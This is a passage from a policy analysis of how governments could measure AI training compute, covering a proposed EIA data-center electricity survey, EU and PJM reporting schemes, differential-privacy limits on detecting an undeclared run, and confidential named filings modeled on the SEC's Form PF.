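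| Frequency | Once a year, on the previous year's energy use |
| Work for respondents | 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours per response |
| Publication | Totals only, under the confidentiality law CIPSEA |
| Deadline for comments | January 26, 2027 |

Voltgrid News reports that the notice doesn't state whether operators must respond, but the EIA probably has the power to make them. The senators' letter quotes the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which requires companies engaged in "major energy consumption" to supply the information the EIA prescribes. The same act was the basis for the 1991 legal opinion that the EIA had to give company figures to the Justice Department, so the CIPSEA confidentiality pledge is an important part of the proposal.

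The pledge also limits what the senators can learn from the survey. The EIA could publish data centers' total electricity use, but not one company's return to show whether that company had kept its promise to pay for its own power.

The White House budget office still has to approve Form EIA-872. The EIA's survey of manufacturers, Form EIA-847, went through the same process. The agency first allowed 60 days for comments in *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes*, then published a further notice in May (EIA, 2026). If Form EIA-872 gets a second comment period of 30 days, the EIA can't send it out before late February 2027.

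The 1 MW threshold is low enough to include any single site capable of a very large training run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, as in the earlier example, 1 MW can power about 670 chips. Those chips would take six years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run, which requires 35 million GPU-hours. A developer could split the run among sites below the threshold, but would need about 24 of them to finish in three months.

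The definition of a site also affects how many records a run spans. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, reports that the survey would cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. If such a campus files one return, a run spread over several of its buildings stays within one record.

A national electricity total from 1,400 respondents should be fairly safe to publish. Smaller tables could expose large operators, because one company may own dozens of sites. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* mentions a Harvard-led estimate that 403 very large American data centers used about 82 TWh in a year. That is nearly half the Berkeley estimate for all data centers in 2023, although the two studies may not be directly comparable. The EIA would have to treat all of a company's sites as one contributor. Unlike the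 Census Bureau, it could also add noise.

### The European scheme

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. Operators report their electricity and water use, the heat they reuse, their servers' processing capacity and the data traffic entering and leaving the site. The European Commission stores the figures in a database and publishes totals and averages, but keeps each site's data confidential.

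Collecting traffic data alongside electricity use helps distinguish training from inference, but a single total for all sites can hide the difference. Suppose a country has two data centers that each use 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. One trains models and has almost no outside traffic, while the other serves users and has a lot. Their combined electricity and traffic could be the same as those of two centers that each serve half as many users. An agency would have to sort the sites into likely training and likely inference before publishing a total for each group.

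Keeping individual returns secret is harder to justify for energy and water than for training compute. People near a data center may want to know how much water that site uses, which a national total doesn't show. The directive behind the EU regulation requires operators to publish much of this information themselves, except for trade secrets. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complains that contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential and that local officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Operators have a reason to resist disclosure, because competitors can also use a site's electricity use to work out a rough limit on its computing capacity.

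### Registers of large electricity users

Grid operators need customers' names because they make decisions about individual customers. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and East, was due to open a Large Load Registry on October 12, 2026. Utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. In a filing that November, PJM set the threshold at 50 MW and said the registry would record each customer's current service. PJM could then study any request for more power, The Vanguard USA reports.

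PJM had also wanted to require large new users to find extra power or risk being cut off first in an emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected that part of the plan, but the registry has other uses. The Department of Energy told FERC that tracking whether each project opens, shrinks or is canceled could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers who caused it, according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*.

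A regional total isn't enough to make these decisions. Maksimov describes a voltage disturbance in Virginia that made 60 data centers switch to their own generators at once. Grid operators had to cut power plant output quickly to prevent wider outages. To avoid a repeat, engineers need to know which sites disconnected and how their safety equipment was set.

PJM's 50 MW threshold is rather high for overseeing AI. A site just below it could run about 33,000 of the hypothetical chips and finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about six weeks without appearing in the registry. The Harvard-led estimate implies that the 403 data centers draw about 23 MW each on average, so even some very large sites may fall below the threshold.

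A new bill could give the EIA a second source of data. The bill, which Congress passed on December 1, 2026, and sent to President Trump, would make data centers using at least 20 MW pay for the extra energy and infrastructure they require (世界新聞網's *資料中心自負電力成本 跨黨派法案國會過關 將送川普簽署*). According to 商傳媒, it would also require the EIA to include computing sites in Form EIA-861, the annual survey of electric utilities.

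The EIA could compare the utilities' figures with the operators' survey responses, but a utility measures only the power it delivers. If a data center takes 60 MW from the grid and produces 40 MW with its own gas turbines, the utility's records cover only 60% of the data center's use. The EIA's pilots asked operators about on-site generation, so Form EIA-872 could fill that gap if the EIA keeps the question.

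### What electricity shows about AI compute

A site's electricity use limits how much computing it can have done. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) compares a 200 MW cloud data center running at 50% of capacity on average with a 125 MW AI training center running at 80%. Both use 876 GWh a year. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for 584 million GPU-hours, or about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP on the invented chip. A site that used this much electricity in a year might have done one training run of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, 17 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or no training at all.

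Adding peak demand would let the EIA see that one center used half its capacity and the other used 80%. But a center that served users heavily day and night could also reach 80%, so steady use alone doesn't prove that a site trained models.

More frequent power readings give better evidence of whether a facility is training models or running inference. Maksimov explains that during training, power demand can jump or fall in less than a second as the chips switch between calculating and saving their progress. Inference demand is usually lower and steadier, but rises at the times of day when more people use the service. The hourly figures the senators requested might show this daily pattern, though they would average out the rapid swings of training. An annual figure shows neither pattern, so the method that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated power readings would not work with annual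 returns.

Operators could instead report separate electricity figures for training and inference, as Maksimov wants Congress to require. This would bring back the problem of classifying jobs, and the figures wouldn't show who used the electricity. In the invented market, Customers 1 and 4 together used 640 million GPU-hours at Provider A, which would take 960 GWh. If both used the same site, its electricity meter couldn't show that one customer was 15 times as large as the other.

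Even very large training runs are hard to detect in a national total. The invented market's training would use about 6 TWh a year, or 3.4% of the Berkeley estimate for all American data centers. A single run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 0.05 TWh, so a 1% error in the national total would exceed the electricity used by 30 such runs.

Electricity is more useful for following growth, but the agency has to account for equipment becoming more efficient. The pilots asked about power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its IT equipment. If a site with a PUE of 1.25 uses 100 GWh, 80 GWh goes to the equipment, including ordinary processors, network hardware and idle machines. PUE also doesn't measure how much calculation the equipment does with each kilowatt-hour. If an operator replaced all its chips with ones that were twice as efficient,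 it could double its compute without using more electricity. Maksimov notes that few companies use the existing measures of IT efficiency, which don't yet cover AI chips.

The EIA could make its survey much more informative by asking what types of AI chips a site has, how many hours they ran and what share of those hours went to training. It already plans to contact the right operators and protect their answers. Its legal authority is stronger for questions about the electricity AI chips use than for a count of training runs, which is less clearly energy information. After the crypto miners' lawsuit, the agency would have good reason to start with the electricity question. It would need to protect answers about training more strictly than its main total, because only a few of the 1,400 respondents would report frontier training.

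## Why totals cannot identify a violator

Even with good figures on GPU-hours, training runs and electricity, an agency would struggle to act against a particular developer, because even exact totals don't show who broke a rule. If the agency protects its run counts with differential privacy, the guarantee also limits how often anyone can detect a single run from those counts.

### The limit on detecting one run

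Suppose a developer in the invented market may have done one large run without declaring it, and an official knows about every other large run. The official uses the published table to decide whether to raise an alarm. Let α be the probability of a false alarm, which is an alarm raised when the undeclared run did not happen. The power of the test is the probability that the official raises an alarm when the run did happen.

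Differential privacy limits the power in two ways. The tables that would lead to an alarm can be at most e^ε times as likely with the run as without it, plus δ. Without the run their probability is α, so

power ≤ e^ε × α + δ

The same rule applies in the other direction to the tables that would not lead to an alarm. Their probability is 1 − α without the run and 1 − power with it, so 1 − α is at most e^ε × (1 − power) + δ. Rearranging gives

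power ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − α − δ)

The lower of the two limits applies. *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proved the first limit for δ = 0. The next table uses α = 5% and δ = 0. Its last column also assumes Laplace noise and an official who initially thought the run was 10% likely.

| ε | Highest possible power | Power with Laplace noise on one count | Chance that an alarm is right |
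|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 11% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% | 23% |
| 2 | 37% | 37% | 45% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 68% |

At ε = 1, the official misses about six out of seven real runs, and more than three-quarters of the alarms are false. The table can't clear an honest developer either, because the official's suspicion falls only from 10% to 9.2% when there is no alarm.

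*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) extends the limits to any δ and proves that a release satisfies differential privacy if and only if no test for any privacy unit can exceed them. The same limits therefore protect the developer and prevent the official from identifying a violator, however the official analyzes the table. A large ε would let the official identify a violator, but it would also remove the developer's protection, because a competitor can run the same test.

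Surveys on sensitive questions have used this trade-off since 1965. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) describes a version in which coin flips decide whether each person answers truthfully or at random. People who did the sensitive thing say yes 75% of the time, and people who didn't say yes 25% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. Researchers can estimate how many people did it, but a "yes" doesn't prove that the person who gave it did.

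The limit covers one privacy unit. If the unit is a run and a developer hid five runs, the same official would raise an alarm about 97% of the time at ε = 1. A table of run counts can therefore expose widespread evasion, but only to an official who knows about all the other runs. If the unit is a customer, the noise hides the five runs too.

With Gaussian noise, ε alone can make detection look easier than it is. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) examines the 2020 census tables for voting districts. Their ε for data on people is 17.14, which would allow almost certain detection in the worst case. But in a million simulations of the Census Bureau's noise for each of two possible records of one person, an attacker who knew everyone else's answers could tell the records apart 74% of the time, with 5% false alarms.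 The same method gives 26% for a compute customer with a total ρ of 0.5 over five years.

Providers could also use the limit to check the agency's software. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* explains that if a test succeeds more often than the limit allows, the real privacy loss must be higher than claimed. Suppose an auditor tried the software many times on invented data, with and without one compute run, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detected that run 30% of the time. The true ε would have to be at least ln(0.30 ÷ 0.05), or about 1.8, so a claim of ε = 1 would be false.

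### Protecting only those who follow the rules

*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls finding unusual records and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks" and proposes publishing noisy counts of unusual records instead. For compute, this would be another count of large runs. According to *DPOAD* (2022), the methods that do detect individual anomalies all relax the definition of differential privacy and generally work only in limited cases.

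The relaxation of differential privacy most relevant to enforcement protects only the innocent. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) considers an intelligence agency that searches a network of phone calls for terrorists. The agency already knows everyone's contacts and can investigate anyone, but each investigation takes resources. It starts from a known terrorist and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any other terrorists it finds. When it runs out of leads, it ranks everyone else by how closely they are connected to the terrorists found so far, adds noise to the ranking, and investigates people in the resulting order.

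The noise lets the agency act on its list of terrorists without revealing much about any innocent person's contacts. In tests on two large social networks, the noisy search found almost as many targets as an exact one. A compute regulator could search through payments or shared accounts in a similar way, but it would first need every customer's named records, which totals were supposed to replace. The method would protect innocent customers from people who saw the results, but not from the regulator.

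### What an exact total leaves out

Suppose the agency publishes exact counts instead. Developers have declared six runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the providers' reports show seven. Somebody may have broken the rule, but the count doesn't reveal who, because Customers 1 to 4 each used enough GPU-hours for such a run. If outsiders knew that only one developer had enough chips, they could identify that developer from the exact count. Dominance rules and noise are meant to prevent this kind of inference.

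The count would also be published late. With 100,000 of the invented chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about two weeks. Under the release calendar described earlier, a run that ended in mid-January would first appear in the May table. By then the developer could have started selling the model or copied it to another country.

The total is also only as accurate as the providers' reports. A provider that helped a customer hide a run would leave it out of its report. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may become less reliable as the companies' incentives to obscure the results grow. Cyffers describes how a statistic changed when it became a target. Once French politicians focused on unemployment figures, later falls often came from new ways of counting that left out some of the unemployed. Similarly, if a high training total led to inspections, providers might start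 to classify doubtful jobs as inference.

A total also gives investigators little evidence to bring to court. The US Constitution requires a search warrant to be based on probable cause and to describe the particular place to be searched, and a national count does not identify one. To impose a penalty, a regulator would have to prove which company did the run.

Routine inspections require less evidence. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court said that workplace-safety inspectors could obtain a warrant for a business chosen under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how workers are spread across industries. By analogy, an AI regulator with inspection powers could use regional totals to decide how many data centers to inspect in each region, without evidence against any of them.

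### From tracking growth to proving a breach

Heim and colleagues say providers' records can be used to study national trends in compute use and to monitor suspected violations of reporting rules. Totals can replace the records for the first use but not the second. They are enough for only some of an AI regulator's tasks, which the next table lists in order of how much detail they need.

| Task | Are totals enough? | What else the regulator needs |
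|---|---|---|
| Tracking growth | Yes | The same coverage every year |
| Setting or revising a threshold | Yes, to see how many runs it would cover | Evidence on which runs are risky |
| Deciding how many staff to hire | Yes | An estimate of the work per run |
| Noticing unreported use | Only if the gap is large | Declarations or an outside measure to compare |
| Opening an inquiry | Only a general one | A company or a site |
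| Proving a breach | No | Verified records of one run and its owner |

The first three tasks can tolerate fairly large errors. Suppose lawmakers want a rule to cover about 20 runs a quarter. With 47 runs above 10^25 FLOP and 7 above 10^26, the threshold should be about 2.8 × 10^25. If noise changed the 7 to 4 or 10, the threshold would be 2.1 or 3.7 × 10^25, which is close enough for a limit that lawmakers would round anyway. If one team of inspectors could review five runs a quarter, the regulator would need one team for 4 runs and two teams for 7 or 10.

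*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator can verify that a model used fewer than a given number of operations without knowing whether setting the limit there reduces the danger.

Totals are an unreliable way to detect unreported use. At ε = 1 and a 5% false alarm rate, a regulator comparing declarations with the published count could reliably detect five missing runs but would usually miss one. An exact count could reveal one missing run, but overestimating every run's compute by 18% could produce the same discrepancy. Totals also can't reveal split runs, because linking the pieces requires job reports with customer identifiers, which Seferis and Fist propose.

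To open an inquiry, the regulator could ask every provider for its records of large runs. This is feasible with fewer than ten providers, and a gap in the totals would be a reasonable ground for asking. But the providers would be handing over named records, so the inquiry would give up the privacy that the totals offered. To prove a breach, the regulator would also have to show that the run crossed the threshold. That can depend on whether the regulator assumes the chips ran at 34% or 40% of their top speed.

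### Comparing reports with chips and electricity

Supporters of totals could answer that a regulator can check providers' reports against an independent measurement instead of trusting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. A data-center operator adds up the compute spent on its declared and verified uses and compares the sum with the most its chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that it didn't do one.

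A government could try the same comparison with national totals. Suppose the providers in the invented market report 3,000 million GPU-hours for the quarter, 1,000 million for training and 2,000 million for inference, and audits suggest this is accurate to within 5%. Sales records show that the country has about 2 million AI chips, which could deliver about 4,380 million GPU-hours if they ran day and night. The remaining 1,380 million might be hidden use, or the chips might simply have been idle 31% of the time. The government can therefore use chip sales to estimate the most hidden use there could have been, but not to show that there was any.

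Electricity gives a better test, because idle chips use much less of it. Suppose meters show that the country's AI data centers used 6 TWh in the quarter, and that each GPU-hour takes 1.5 kilowatt-hours including cooling, give or take 10%. The comparison then has three steps:

1. The electricity implies between 3,640 and 4,440 million GPU-hours, with a central estimate of 4,000 million.
2. The reports, with their own error, allow for between 2,850 and 3,150 million.
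3. The gap is therefore between 490 and 1,590 million GPU-hours, with a central estimate of 1,000 million.

Even the lowest figure is well above zero. Idle chips wouldn't explain the central estimate. If they drew a fifth of full power, 1,380 million idle hours would add only about 0.4 TWh to the 4.5 TWh that the reported use requires. The government would therefore have good reason to think its reports were incomplete.

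But it would know little about what was missing. If the gap were all training, it would be enough for 14 to 46 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or one run of 1.4 to 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The gap could also be all inference, or a developer's own cluster that the survey didn't cover. Ordinary servers in the same buildings could account for the whole central estimate if they used 1.5 TWh. The three steps don't show which company was responsible, or whether anyone broke a law.

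The comparison could also miss a serious violation. With these error ranges, hidden use would have to exceed about 465 million GPU-hours before the reports clearly failed to match the electricity data. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 350 million GPU-hours, so it could go unnoticed. Detecting one run of 10^26 FLOP in the national total would require the two errors together to be only about 1%.

The same comparison works much better at one site. The 125 MW training center described earlier delivers about 146 million GPU-hours a quarter. With the same percentage errors, the comparison would detect hidden use there above about 23 million GPU-hours, which is less than the 35 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes. But the method is precise enough for enforcement only if the regulator has that site's meter readings and that operator's report instead of totals.

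The proposals for international verification therefore work mostly with individual sites. Even at a single site, declared and measured compute may differ for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Comparing GPU-hours instead of FLOP avoids this error. An inspector could also get temporary access to the code, record the power use and network traffic of approved jobs, and check whether later activity departs from those patterns.

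Baker and colleagues distinguish accounting for all use at known data centers from making sure there are no hidden ones. A national comparison mixes these two tasks. If a hidden site appears in neither the providers' reports nor the electricity figures for AI data centers, both totals are too low and there may be no gap between them. Chip sales could reveal that chips were missing. To trace them to a buyer or a place, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, along with satellite images. It also considers inspecting aluminum smelters, whose high electricity use could disguise a secret data center.

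### Public totals with confidential named filings

A government could publish totals and also require companies to report the largest runs to a regulator by name. American financial regulators already do something similar with private funds. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced Form PF, on which advisers to hedge funds and other private funds confidentially report each fund's size, borrowing and investments. The SEC publishes quarterly statistics based on the filings and rounds or withholds figures that might expose one adviser.

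The SEC has told advisers that it doesn't intend to publish identifiable Form PF data but may use the filings in enforcement. Because the filings identify advisers, the SEC can also penalize those who don't file. In 2018 it charged 13 advisers with repeatedly failing to file, and each agreed to pay $75,000. A published total could not have supported those cases, because the SEC needed to know which advisers had to file and which of them hadn't.

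For compute, the named channel could be limited to runs above 10^26 FLOP. In the invented market, that would be 7 of the 47 runs. The filings would not identify the other 40, and Customers 5 and 6 would never appear in them because neither used enough GPU-hours for such a run. But if every run were at the bottom of its size band, the seven named runs would account for 80% of all the operations, so the filings would still expose most large-scale training to the regulator.

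Whether this defeats the purpose of the totals depends on who is not supposed to see developers' data. Competitors and the public would still see only protected figures, so the totals would still help prevent a rival from estimating a developer's costs. But the largest developers would lose nearly all the privacy from the government that totals alone would give them. Named records would again put their trade secrets in one place, where they could be spied on or leaked. More people can also gain access over time. The SEC, for example, shares Form PF data with the council of regulators that watches for threats to the financial system.

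The regulator could reduce these risks by asking for only a few details, such as the developer's name, the month and the size band of the run. Or providers could keep the named records themselves and hand them over only on legal demand. That would avoid a central file, but the regulator would have to know when to ask. A gap between declared runs and the published count could prompt a demand, although noise would hide a single missing run.

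In either design, the government would have to collect the named filings separately from any survey protected by a statistical firewall. The loss of privacy depends mainly on where it sets the filing threshold. At 10^27 FLOP, the regulator would receive one named filing a quarter in the invented market. At 10^25, it would receive all 47, and publishing only totals would hide those runs only from people outside the government.
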